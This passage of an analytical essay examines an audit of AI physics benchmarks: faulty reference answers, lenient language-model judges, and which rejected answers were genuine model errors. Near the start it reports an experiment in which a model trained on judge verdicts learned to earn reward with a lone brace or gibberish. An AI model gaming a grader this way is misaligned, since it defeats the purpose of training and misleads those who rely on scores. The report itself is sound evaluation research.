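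A flexible judge can also accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues gave several small language models the answers that a rule-based grader had not accepted. One of the better models had an average precision of 79%, so about one in five of the answers it accepted was wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted meaningless symbols, such as a single opening brace, about 30% of the time. Size alone does not solve this problem, because a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted them 19% of the time, while a general model of the same size did so only 0.4% of the time.

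Wrongly accepted answers do the most harm when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned after about 450 training steps to earn rewards by writing a single brace or long strings of gibberish. GPT-5.6-Sol could not have learned this in the audit, because taking a benchmark does not train the model on the judge's verdicts. A judge could still accept a plausible but wrong answer, and this risk matters most for HLE-Physics, where a language model accepted 104 answers that no physicist reviewed. The Yale team also used a language-model judge for all its corrected scores, and the preprint gives no estimate of how often that judge accepts a wrong answer.

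## Faulty questions and faulty reference answers

Benchmark errors are the largest group in the Yale audit, accounting for 143 of the 250 rejections. Some questions are sound but have a wrong reference answer. Others lack information that the solver needs, allow two readings with different answers, or depend on an unstated convention. Ansari and colleagues count all of these together, but they publish examples of each kind, and a reader can check most of them with a few lines of algebra.

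### A wrong reference answer

One problem in HLE-Physics concerns four distant stars. An observer sees the same angle between every pair of them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, finds that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are 90° apart and that $S_3$ is 135° from each of them. The task is to find $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ for the second observer, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between stars $i$ and $j$.

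Motion shifts the apparent positions of stars, but one combination of the angles stays fixed. In relativity a light ray has a four-momentum, which joins its energy $E_i$ and its momentum into one object. The product of two four-momenta (energy times energy, minus the dot product of the momenta) is the same for every observer. In units where the speed of light is 1, two light rays have

$$p_i\cdot p_j = E_iE_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} \equiv 1-\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{p_i\cdot p_j}{E_iE_j}.$$

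The two observers measure different energies for the same ray, so each $s_{ij}$ changes from one to the other. But in the combination

$$\frac{s_{14}\,s_{23}}{s_{12}\,s_{34}}$$

every star's energy appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and the energies cancel. Both observers must therefore get the same number. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the number is 1. For the second, $s_{12} = 1-\cos 90° = 1$ and $s_{23} = 1-\cos 135° = 1+\sqrt2/2$, which gives

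$$\frac{s_{14}}{s_{34}} = \frac{s_{12}}{s_{23}} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt2/2} = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586.$$

This was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The reference answer, $-\sqrt2$, is impossible because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. According to the reviewer, the reference solution has the correct algebraic expression, and its only error is in the final arithmetic. A model that made the same error would have been marked correct.

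A problem in PHYBench has a similar fault. A medium flows at a constant velocity $\mathbf{u}$ relative to a frame $S$, and two spacecraft travel through it at equal speeds relative to the medium. Given their speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ in $S$ and the angle $\alpha$ between their directions, the task is to find the smallest possible $u$. The reference answer is an expression that simplifies to zero. But if $u$ were zero, the medium would be at rest in $S$, and the spacecraft's speeds relative to it would be $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are not generally equal.

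The right formula takes only a little more work. With $\gamma_i = (1-v_i^2/c^2)^{-1/2}$, the two speeds through the medium are equal when

$$\gamma_1\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_1}{c^2}\right) = \gamma_2\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_2}{c^2}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbf{u}\cdot(\gamma_1\mathbf{v}_1-\gamma_2\mathbf{v}_2) = c^2(\gamma_1-\gamma_2).$$

The shortest $\mathbf{u}$ that satisfies this points along the vector in brackets (or directly against it), so

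$$u_{\min} = \frac{c^2\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{\sqrt{\gamma_1^2v_1^2+\gamma_2^2v_2^2-2\gamma_1\gamma_2v_1v_2\cos\alpha}}.$$

GPT-5.6-Sol gave exactly this. PHYBench's makers had students try its problems before release, and this reference answer still got through.

### Missing information

In one PRISM-Physics question, an electron is emitted and then detected, and the solver must choose its time of flight from 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds. The question contains little else, and it gives no distance, speed, energy or voltage. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds.

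All three times are physically possible. An electron accelerated from rest covers one metre in 33 nanoseconds at about 2,600 volts, 66 nanoseconds at 650 volts, and 330 nanoseconds at 26 volts. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to select an option, and the reviewer agreed. PRISM-Physics draws on existing exercises, so this question may well be missing a figure or an earlier part that supplied the numbers.

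A model that ignored the gap and guessed would have had a one-in-three chance of being marked correct, while a model that correctly pointed out the gap would have had none. Such lucky guesses also hide faulty questions from an audit that starts with answers marked wrong.

### Ambiguous wording

UGPhysics has a question about a particle of mass $m$ subject to a restoring force $-kx$, which pulls it toward equilibrium at $x=0$, and a resistive force $-r\dot{x}$, which opposes its motion. The solver must decide whether, for certain initial conditions, the particle can return to equilibrium more quickly when $r<r_0$ than when $r=r_0$. The question never defines $r_0$, though anyone who has studied damped oscillation will recognise it as the critical value $2\sqrt{mk}$, below which the particle oscillates.

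GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes, and the reference answer is no. Suppose that the particle starts from rest at $x_0$, and let $\omega=\sqrt{k/m}$. With critical damping,

$$x(t) = x_0(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}.$$

Both factors that multiply $x_0$ stay positive for all $t\geq 0$, so the particle creeps toward equilibrium forever and never reaches it. With half the critical damping,

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{-\omega t/2}\left(\cos\omega_1t+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sin\omega_1t\right), \qquad \omega_1 = \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,\omega.$$

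The bracket is zero when $\omega_1t=2\pi/3$, so the particle reaches equilibrium at $t\approx 2.42/\omega$. At that moment the critically damped particle still has 30% of the distance to go, so the answer to the question, taken literally, is yes.

The question's writer probably meant something else. The underdamped particle passes through equilibrium and swings out to 16% of $x_0$ on the other side, and a car suspension designer would not say that it had "returned" yet. The reviewer suggested that the intended meaning might have been "without overshoot" but noted that the question does not include those words.

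Textbooks use the phrase both ways. OpenStax's *Damped Harmonic Motion* defines critical damping as the condition in which an oscillator returns "as quickly as possible to its equilibrium position", then explains that a system with less damping returns faster but overshoots. Nave's *Critical Damping* more carefully states that critical damping gives the quickest approach to zero amplitude, while an underdamped oscillator reaches the zero position sooner and then oscillates around it.

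The reference answer can be wrong even if returning means "settling down". If a particle has returned once its displacement stays below 5% of the starting value, then 0.7 times the critical damping gets it there in about $2.9/\omega$, compared with $4.7/\omega$ for critical damping. It overshoots by only 4.6%, which is within the limit. The reference answer is right if the solver forbids any overshoot, or if "more quickly" refers to the rate of decay after a long time. A student could guess that a lecturer wanted one of these readings, but the question gives no reason to prefer them.

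### An unstated convention

Challenge 44 of CritPt concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a much-studied model of magnetism. Quantum spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb, and each interacts with its three neighbours through the $x$, $y$ or $z$ component of the spins, depending on the direction of the link. The challenge specifies a lattice of 3 × 2 cells with opposite edges joined and equal couplings $J_x=J_y=J_z=1$. The solver must count the ground states (the states of lowest energy), say how many of them belong to a class called the flux-free sector, and give their energy to three decimal places.

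The problem statement does not write out the Hamiltonian, the formula for the energy. Physicists describe a spin of this kind with either the Pauli matrices $\sigma^x,\sigma^y,\sigma^z$, whose measured values are $\pm1$, or the spin operators $S^\alpha=\sigma^\alpha/2$, whose values are $\pm\frac12$. Every term in the Hamiltonian multiplies two of them, and

$$S_i^\alpha S_j^\alpha = \tfrac14\,\sigma_i^\alpha\sigma_j^\alpha.$$

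A single link with coupling 1 therefore has a lowest energy of $-1$ in the first convention and $-\frac14$ in the second. The same factor of four applies to the whole lattice, so a correct calculation can still give an energy that is off by a factor of four. The two counts are the same in both conventions, because multiplying every energy by the same positive number does not change which states are lowest.

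Even a specialist could not be certain which convention the challenge uses. Kitaev (2006), in *Anyons in an exactly solved model and beyond*, defined the model with Pauli matrices and named the couplings $J_x$, $J_y$ and $J_z$, as the challenge does. But physicists who look for this behaviour in real materials often use spin operators. *Orbital physics in transition metal compounds* (2017) writes the interaction as $K_{ij}S_i^\gamma S_j^\gamma$, and *Exchange interactions in $d^{5}$ Kitaev materials* (2022) also uses $S$. Both call the coupling $K$, so the challenge's use of $J$ makes Pauli matrices the better guess, but the Yale team's rule requires an unambiguous inference. CritPt's official answers are not public, so an outside solver cannot find out which convention the author used.

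The reviewer repaired the question by writing the Hamiltonian in Pauli matrices, with a minus sign in front of each sum. This fixes both the factor of four and the sign convention, though the sign matters less because Kitaev showed that reversing the sign of a coupling leaves the ground-state energy unchanged.

### A repair that changed the reference answer

Adding a missing definition, as in the Kitaev challenge, leaves the original problem recognisable. Problem 31 of CMT-Benchmark needed more. It concerns the quantum Ising model, in which neighbouring spins lower their energy by pointing the same way along the $z$ direction:

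$$H = \sum_i\left(g\,\sigma_i^z + h\,\sigma_i^x\right) - \sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z.$$

The field $h$ pulls the spins sideways and opposes this order, while $g$ pushes them all one way along $z$. The solver must choose which of four statements are true. The original reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). After the repair, the reference answer was (a), (b) and (c), and the model's first answer matched it.

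According to statement (a), the excitation energy vanishes at $h=1$ and $g=0$. This is true for a one-dimensional chain if the sum includes each neighbouring pair once, because the excitation energy is then $2|1-h|$. If the sum over $i$ and $j$ counts each pair twice, the coupling doubles and the excitation energy vanishes at $h=2$. On a square lattice with each pair counted once, it vanishes near $h=3.04$. The original question didn't specify the dimension or how pairs are counted, and the repaired version specifies both.

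Statement (b) claims that there is a symmetry-breaking transition at a finite value of $h$. When $g=0$, up and down along $z$ are equivalent. The spins line up in one of these two directions when $h$ is small but not when it is large, so there is a transition between the two regimes. A nonzero $g$ already favors one direction, so there is no symmetry to break. The statement did not specify $g$, and the original reference solution omitted the transition at $g=0$. The repair adds the condition $g=0$, which makes (b) true.

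Statement (c), that the correlation $\langle\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z\rangle$ between two spins vanishes exponentially with distance at $h=10$ and $g=1$, is false. The field $g$ gives every spin an average along $z$ of about 0.12 in magnitude, so the correlation between distant spins tends to the square of that average, about 0.015, rather than to zero. The connected correlation, which is the ordinary correlation minus the product of the two spins' averages, does vanish.

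The reviewer rewrote (c) in terms of the connected correlation and kept it as a true statement. Statement (d), about a different correlation, was false before and after the rewrite.

If the reviewer had added the dimension, the counting and the condition $g=0$ in (b) but left (c) as written, the correct answer would have been (a) and (b), which the model originally chose. The reviewer instead changed (c) to match what the author had evidently meant. That was sensible, but the model had originally been marked wrong for reading a formula correctly.

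### When the team repaired questions and when it dropped them

Reviewers repaired faulty questions only in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and only where they saw a defensible repair. Ansari and colleagues say they limited repairs to correcting reference solutions and adding assumptions needed for a unique answer. The change to statement (c) of the Ising question seems to stretch that limit, since it replaces a false claim with a true one. Reviewers repaired 48 of the 51 faulty questions in the two benchmarks, which suggests that most had reasonable physics in them.

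The team dropped all 143 faulty questions on the other four benchmarks. Repairing the time-of-flight question would have meant inventing the experiment, but the stars question needed only one corrected number. The dropped questions therefore include some that the model had answered correctly, which matters for the corrected scores.

### The share of faulty questions in each benchmark

| Benchmark | Questions covered | Benchmark errors | Share |
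|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | At least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | 38% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | At least 26% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | At least 18% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | At least 13% |

The four figures marked "at least" are minimums by the team's own standard, because reviewers saw only rejected answers in those cases. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they also found faults that had not caused the model's answer to be marked wrong, so the gap between CMT-Benchmark and HLE-Physics may be smaller than it looks. If a third of the 104 HLE-Physics questions with accepted answers are faulty, the benchmark's share of faulty questions would also be 60%.

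The figures for PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics come from random samples of 100, so each could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction by chance. For CritPt, the team reviewed the 56 of 70 questions for which it could find specialists. The faulty share of the full set would be 30% if the other 14 are all sound and 50% if they are all faulty. Anthropic's experts also found faults in CritPt and separately corrected 31 of its problem statements.

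The three benchmarks written by experts have the highest shares, which is surprising because specialists had checked the problems in CMT-Benchmark and spent many hours reviewing those in CritPt. Part of the gap arises because the Yale audit reviewed these two benchmarks more fully, but that doesn't explain the high share in HLE-Physics. A more likely reason is that students have had years to complain about errors in textbook exercises, while hardly anyone has tried a new research-level problem. Colleagues from the same field also often miss an unstated assumption because they supply it without noticing.

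### How much an expert reader should supply

The team's rule excuses any missing assumption that a solver can infer unambiguously, which settles the extreme cases. Even an expert cannot infer how far the electron travelled, whereas anyone who can solve the damping problem will understand $r_0$. The Kitaev and Ising questions fall in between. In the Ising question, a specialist would probably infer the missing assumption from $h=1$, the well-known critical value of the one-dimensional chain. GPT-5.6-Sol chose statement (a) both before and after the repair.

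Solvers should arguably do some of this work, since choosing the right simplification is a large part of physics. Sous gives the example of Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, who studied phase transitions in three dimensions by solving the problem in slightly fewer than four and then extrapolating. A benchmark that spells out every assumption makes many of these choices for the model, so a high score is little evidence that the model can make them itself.

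But this argument supports leaving out only some kinds of information. Whether a solver may ignore air resistance depends on how large its effect is, so a good physicist can work out the answer and a bad one may get it wrong. Pauli matrices and spin operators describe the same physics, so physical judgement can't show which one the author meant. A question that doesn't specify which to use tests whether the solver shares the author's habits. The word "return" in the damping question has the same problem.

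Closed-ended benchmarks make underspecified questions a bigger problem. A physicist who gets such a question from a colleague can ask for clarification, or state an assumption and answer on that basis. A closed-ended benchmark has one reference answer, so an answer based on a different but reasonable assumption usually gets no credit, even if the solver states the assumption clearly. Writers of these questions therefore need to be more explicit than physicists normally are with one another.

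The reviewers may have been too generous on the four benchmarks with rejected answers. They could see the model's response, and a well-argued response can make a second reading of a question seem more natural. But the results from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are evidence against this being the main explanation. Reviewers there were supposed to outline their own approach first, and they still found faults in 51 of 106 questions (48%).

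The students nonetheless disagreed mainly about what counted as a benchmark error. Two reviewers gave different labels to 56 questions, and on 53 of these only one of them chose benchmark error. Even if the third reviewers had labelled all 53 as benchmark errors, and had been wrong each time, 90 of the 143 benchmark errors would remain. Up to 54 of those 90 had only one reviewer, which partly explains why they went uncontested.

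## Genuine physics errors by the model

The News International calls the 12 remaining cases "genuine physics errors". Ansari and colleagues call them model errors, a label that applies whether the model misread the question, dropped a minus sign or misunderstood a law of nature.

### Where the model errors are

Eight of the 12 physics errors are on HLE-Physics. PRISM-Physics has none, but that count depended on third reviews of two questions. For each, one of the first two reviewers had blamed the model, and the third review found that the model was not at fault.

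The separate audits found five more physics errors in CritPt and two more in CMT-Benchmark, all on questions that were sound as originally written. The CritPt errors are from the benchmark's original version. Its makers have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt* page.

The preprint includes full examples of benchmark errors and grader errors, but it does not list the 12 model errors or identify which of its other examples are among them. It does describe a different, larger group of failures.

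### The 45 persistently missed questions

This group comes from the corrected evaluation, in which GPT-5.6-Sol attempted each of the 462 retained questions four times. On 45 of them, about one in ten, the judge accepted fewer than two of the four answers. Nineteen of the 45 are from HLE-Physics.

The pass@4 scores make it possible to work out how many questions the model never got right:

| Benchmark | Retained questions | No accepted answer in four attempts | Model errors found in the audit |
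|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 10 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 87 | 4 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 5 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 1 | 2 |
| CritPt | 54 | 3 | 5 |

The third column adds up to 26, so the model failed 26 of the 45 questions on every attempt and got each of the other 19 right once. The model's failures are concentrated in this small set of questions, which accounts for about 70% of all rejected attempts in the corrected evaluation.

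The 45 and the 12 come from separate runs with different graders, however, so the 45 are not an enlarged version of the 12. On HLE-Physics, the model could also use tools only on its fifth attempt in the audit run but on every attempt in the corrected evaluation. A language-model judge's verdicts determined which questions were among the 45, whereas a physicist had to label each of the 12 as a model error.

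At most eight of the 19 persistently missed HLE-Physics questions can be among the 12 errors from the audit run. A grader or a reviewer accepted the model's answers to the other 108 retained questions in that run, so at least 11 of the 19 had been answered acceptably before. This can happen when the model gets a question right only some of the time. For example, if it succeeds one time in four, it has a 76% chance of at least one right answer in five attempts, which keeps the question out of the 12 if the grader recognises the answer. It also has a 74% chance of fewer than two right answers in four attempts, which puts the question among the 45. The audit run found questions that the model could hardly ever answer, while the later group also includes questions that it answers unreliably.

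The three PRISM-Physics questions in the table are harder to explain. The model had only one attempt at each in the audit run, and the grader or a reviewer accepted all three answers. It then failed each question four times in a row. The first answers may have been lucky, but the judge may have rejected correct answers, or the reference answers may contain unnoticed errors. Some of the 45 may therefore not be the model's mistakes.

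Ansari and colleagues describe three recurring patterns in these questions. The model answers a similar question instead of the one it was asked, overlooks cases that the problem allows, or applies a known result where it does not hold.

### Answering a related question

In one example, GPT-5.6-Sol reported $1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128$ ($35/384$) when the question called for $48 + 16 + 128$ (192).

These numbers match a standard exercise in quantum field theory. In $\phi^4$ theory, a simple model of interacting particles, four lines meet at every interaction. Physicists draw each contribution to a calculation as a diagram, and the second-order vacuum diagrams have two interaction points and no lines that lead outside. The two points have eight line-ends between them, and there are 105 ways to join eight ends in pairs:

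- In 24 of them, all four lines run from one point to the other.
- In 72, two lines connect the points, and each point also has a loop of its own.
- In the other 9, the points are separate, with two loops each.

The theory divides each count by $2!\,(4!)^2 = 1{,}152$, which gives weights of $1/48$, $1/16$ and $1/128$. A diagram's symmetry factor is usually the denominator of its weight, so the three symmetry factors are 48, 16 and 128.

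The model had evidently found all three diagrams and counted them correctly, which is the difficult part, but it then added the weights instead of the symmetry factors. If anything, the sum of the weights is more natural, because weights enter a physical calculation, while a sum of symmetry factors has no obvious use. Some physicists also call the weight itself the "symmetry factor", so a strict reviewer could have called this an unstated convention, like the one in the Kitaev challenge, and classified the case as a benchmark error. If the term has its usual meaning, the model misread which quantity the question asked for.

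The other example is a question about sodium light that excluded a particular wavelength, which the model used anyway. The solver has to discard the excluded value before starting and check at the end that it wasn't used. Again the failure is in reading and checking, and a person who makes this mistake may know the optics perfectly well.

### Overlooking allowed cases

In these errors, the solver understands the question but considers too few possibilities. One example involves superconductivity, in which electrons form pairs that carry current without resistance. Many models of solids include a hopping term, which sets how easily a single electron moves from one atom to the next. GPT-5.6-Sol overlooked the possibility of superconductivity when this term is zero.

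The mistake is tempting. If no electron can move, it seems that no current can flow. But zero hopping only prevents electrons from moving one at a time, and a model may contain another term that moves them in pairs. A simple case is

$$H = -J\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle}\left(P_i^\dagger P_j + P_j^\dagger P_i\right),$$

where $P_j$ removes a pair of electrons from site $j$, $P_i^\dagger$ creates one on site $i$, and $J$ is positive. There is no single-electron hopping in this formula. On a partly filled square lattice at zero temperature, the pairs still move together as a superconductor. To rule out superconductivity at zero hopping, a solver has to check every other term for one that can move a pair. This failure does concern physics, because the wrong step is a belief about what makes a current possible.

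In challenge 18 of CritPt, the model overlooked complex values of the parameters. Complex numbers, which include the square root of $-1$, are part of ordinary quantum mechanics, and leaving them out can change an answer completely. Take a single spin in the state $a|{\uparrow}\rangle + b|{\downarrow}\rangle$, with $|a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$. Its average along the $y$ direction is

$$\langle\sigma^y\rangle = 2\,\mathrm{Im}(a^*b).$$

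This quantity is always zero if $a$ and $b$ are real, but it reaches its maximum of 1 when $a = 1/\sqrt2$ and $b = i/\sqrt2$. Someone who searched for the maximum only among real numbers would get zero, even with correct algebra.

A correct solution to such a problem starts by stating which values the parameters may take and justifies any restriction to real ones. GPT-5.6-Sol would surely say, if asked, that quantum amplitudes can be complex, so this error is mainly a failure of checking. But deciding which possibilities matter is also a large part of what physicists mean by understanding a problem.

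### Applying a result outside its scope

One problem in this group concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. Students learn that the centre of mass continues along the original parabola because the forces between the fragments cancel. This is presumably the result at issue here.

This holds only while gravity is the only outside force. Once one fragment lands, the ground pushes on it, and the centre of mass leaves the parabola. This can matter in a textbook version of the problem, where a shell bursts into two equal pieces at the top of its path, a horizontal distance $L$ from the gun. One piece lands back at the gun. If both land at the same moment, the centre of mass lands at $2L$, where the whole shell would have landed, so the second piece must land at $4L$.

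Now suppose that the burst also throws the first piece downward and the second upward. Let $T$ be the time the unexploded shell would have taken to fall, and let the second piece stay in the air for $sT$. The first piece then falls for $T/s$, because the two vertical velocities are equal and opposite and the product of the two fall times is always $T^2$. To get back to the gun, the first piece needs a horizontal velocity of $-sL/T$. Momentum conservation gives the second piece $(2+s)L/T$, and in a time $sT$ it travels $s(2+s)L$ from the point of the burst. It therefore lands at a distance from the gun of

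$$L + s(2+s)L = (1+s)^2L.$$

With $s = 1$ this is $4L$, as before. With $s = 1.5$ it is $6.25L$, over 50% farther. A correct solution has to check whether the fragments land at the same time and, if they don't, follow each one separately. Knowing a law includes knowing when it applies, so this is the clearest physics error of all the examples.

The last example involves the spectral action, a scheme for deriving the equations of gravity and the other forces from the eigenvalues of the Dirac operator $D$. GPT-5.6-Sol borrowed a minus sign from a related result that did not carry over to the problem.

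Signs are treacherous in this subject because different authors define the same quantities with opposite signs. A typical calculation needs the sum of $e^{-tD^2}$ over all eigenvalues, for small $t$. On a two-dimensional surface, the first terms are

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,e^{-tD^2} = \frac{1}{4\pi t}\int\left(2 - \frac{tR}{6} + \dots\right)dA,$$

where $R$ is the curvature, with a sign convention that makes it positive on a sphere. An author who uses the opposite convention for $R$ will print a plus sign in the same place. Both formulas are correct, but someone who copies the sign from one and the definition of $R$ from the other gets a wrong answer.

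One way to catch such an error is to try the formula on a case that can be worked out independently. On a sphere of radius 1, the eigenvalues of $D$ are $\pm1, \pm2, \pm3$ and so on, and $+k$ and $-k$ each occur $2k$ times. The sum is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}4k\,e^{-tk^2} = \frac{2}{t} - \frac13 + \dots$$

The general formula gives the same result, since this sphere has $R = 2$ and an area of $4\pi$. The wrong sign would have given $+\frac13$. A correct solution to the spectral-action problem needs either a check like this one or a derivation from the problem's own definitions. The model's mistake was a physics error if it came from treating the two situations as physically alike, but a careless one if it came from copying a formula without comparing definitions.

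### Whether "physics error" is the right name

Two of the six examples, the exploding projectile and superconductivity at zero hopping, are physics errors in the ordinary sense. The symmetry factors and the sodium wavelength are reading mistakes, the complex parameters are mostly a checking mistake, and the minus sign could be a mistake in either physics or checking. Ansari and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate patterns, so the proportions here can't be used to estimate the mix among the 45 questions, let alone the 12. The examples do show that "model error" is a more accurate term than "physics error", because a model can get a sound question wrong for reasons that have little to do with physics.

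The term "physics error" is also misleading because it leaves out some failures. The graders look only at final answers, so a model that always assumes the fragments land together will get full marks whenever they do. The term also misses failures that develop over a long project, such as the tendency Sous describes for models to drift and forget work they have already established.

The distinction affects what a user can do about a mistake. A physicist who asked for symmetry factors and got a fraction below 1 would notice at once and could fix it with a single follow-up question. The projectile error is harder to spot because $4L$ is a plausible distance and many readers would accept the argument behind it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that small changes, such as supplying missing context or allowing more attempts, would fix most of the reported failures. More attempts would help with the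 questions the model got right once in four tries, but the user would still have to recognise which answer was right.

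## What the count of 12 in 250 does and does not show

The News International summed up the audit by saying that "bad tests, not weak models, explain low scores". It also reported the view of Sous that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. A reader could easily conclude that AI models hardly ever get physics wrong. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The reviewers labeled the 250 rejected answers correctly.
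2. If they did not label an answer a model error, the answer was correct.
3. The 250 answers are a fair sample of what AI models do when they fail.
4. Only 12 of the 250 were model errors, so models rarely make mistakes in physics.

Ansari and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that frontier models "are not failing these physics problems". But Sous says in his essay that the same models make "equally shocking mistakes" alongside their astonishing feats, so he at least does not think errors are rare in every kind of work.

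### Were the labels right?

The students who reviewed the 250 answers could see an AI system's preliminary review, and such reviews can be badly wrong. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's errors. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. One paper said its galaxy simulations matched observations, which the AI counted as an error. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

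An AI reviewer with the same tendency would have biased the Yale audit in GPT-5.6-Sol's favor. If it wrongly found fault with a sound question and the student agreed, the audit would count a model error as a benchmark error. The risk would be greater if the reviewer was GPT-5.6-Sol or a closely related model, because it would probably accept GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning. Ansari and colleagues do not name the reviewing system.

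On the other hand, Durrett reports that experts spotted the astrophysics errors quickly, and the Yale students clearly did some thinking of their own. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and disagreed on 56. If both had read the same preliminary review, and it favored one label, at least one of them must have departed from it each time, so students departed from it in at least 56 of the 392 reviews, or one in seven. But a shared preliminary review would also have made the students more likely to choose the same label, so their 71.4% agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

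The team could test this directly by having new reviewers label some of the same cases without the AI's comments. The closest to such a test so far is the separate audit of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. Reviewers there were supposed to sketch their own approach first, and they still found far more faulty questions than model errors.

The recorded disagreements also limit how far the count could move. On 22 questions, one of the first two reviewers blamed the model and the other did not. Suppose that $k$ of the final 12 model errors came from these disputes. The remaining $12-k$ did not depend on them, so if every dispute had gone against the model, the total would have been

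$$(12-k) + 22 = 34-k.$$

This cannot exceed 34, or 13.6% of the 250. The same calculation for each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Final model errors | Disputes over model error | Highest possible total | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 21.4% |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 16.1% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.7% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9.1% |
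| Total | 250 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 13.6% |

The limit of 34 accounts only for the disputes that the team recorded. It assumes that the labels are correct wherever two reviewers agreed and on the 54 questions that had only one reviewer. If second reviewers had disputed those 54 at the same rates as the others, there would have been about five more disputes over model error, raising the limit to about 39, or 16% of the 250. Model errors could be the majority only if the reviewers had a widespread shared bias.

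### Were the other 238 answers correct?

If the labels are right, the 95 answers labeled as grader errors were correct. The 143 labeled as benchmark errors may or may not have been correct, because that label describes the question, not the answer.

The count of 12 excludes any mistakes GPT-5.6-Sol may have made on faulty questions. It was certainly right on some of them, such as those about the four stars and the electron's time of flight.

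A defect in the question may not be the reason an answer was rejected, because a model can still match the reference answer to a defective question. In Ansari and colleagues' own results for CMT-Benchmark, reviewers found defects in 30 of the 50 questions (60%). With the original questions and reference answers, the judge accepted 122 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 200 attempts. The 20 sound questions account for at most 80 of these, so the model matched the original reference answer in at least 42 of its 120 attempts at defective questions. The judge rejected only 39% of all attempts, which contradicts Ansari and colleagues' argument that a model's measured error rate can never fall below the share of defective questions because the model fails those whatever it does.

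This happens when a solver fills a gap in the question the way its author did, or when the defect does not affect the final answer. The defect may then be harmless in practice, and a rejected answer to the same question may be wrong for an unrelated reason.

It still makes sense to leave defective questions out of the model errors. If a question has no definite answer, a reviewer has nothing to mark the model against. By the same reasoning, though, these questions should not count as successes either. Leaving them out altogether reduces the 250 rejections to 107:

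| Benchmark | Rejections on sound questions | Grader errors | Model errors | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 12 | 4 | 8 | 66.7% |
| PHYBench | 43 | 40 | 3 | 7.0% |
| PRISM-Physics | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| UGPhysics | 4 | 3 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Total | 107 | 95 | 12 | 11.2% |

On HLE-Physics, the model was wrong in two out of three of these cases. With only twelve cases, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Still, HLE-Physics is the only one of the four benchmarks with expert-written questions, which the Yale team gives more weight, and a rejection there meant something quite different from a rejection on PRISM-Physics.

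The overall 11.2% is low largely because two of the graders were poor. On HLE-Physics, the judge accepted about 96% of the right answers in the audit run. If the graders for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics had done as well, the four benchmarks would have had about 13 grader errors instead of 95. The same 12 model errors would then have made up nearly half of the rejections on sound questions.

Results on the corrected benchmarks give some evidence of how GPT-5.6-Sol would have done on the faulty questions if they had been sound. On the corrected version of CMT-Benchmark, the judge accepted 171 of its 196 attempts. Even if all 80 attempts at the questions that needed no repair were accepted, at least 91 of the 116 attempts at repaired questions, or 78%, must have been accepted too. The same calculation for CritPt gives at least 49 of 76, or 64%. The model could therefore do most of the repaired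 problems. Many of the 143 rejected answers are probably correct on a reasonable reading of the question, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

### Do the 250 answers represent the mistakes of AI models?

All the answers came from GPT-5.6-Sol, and another model's answers could have been rejected for a different mix of reasons even if it was equally good at physics. On PHYBench, for example, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same corrected score on the retained questions (90.2% and 89.9%), but with the original questions and marking they scored 26.5% and 46.5%. The original grader apparently had less trouble reading Gemini's answers, so an audit of Gemini would probably have found fewer grader errors on PHYBench and a larger share of genuine mistakes among the rejected answers.

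The 250 are not a fair sample of GPT-5.6-Sol's own mistakes either, because the repeated attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench filtered out most of its occasional slips. The corrected evaluation gives an idea of how common such slips are. The judge rejected 133 of 812 attempts on these two benchmarks, including 56 on the 14 questions that the model never got right and 77 on questions that it answered correctly at least once.

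A user who asks a question once is exposed to both kinds of failure. That the model might have got the answer right on the next try doesn't help a physicist who is relying on it, unless there is some way to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

The reviewers also saw none of the 252 accepted answers. If 12 of these, or about one in 21, contained physics errors, the model's total number of physics errors would double from 12 to 24.

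### How often does the model fail on sound questions?

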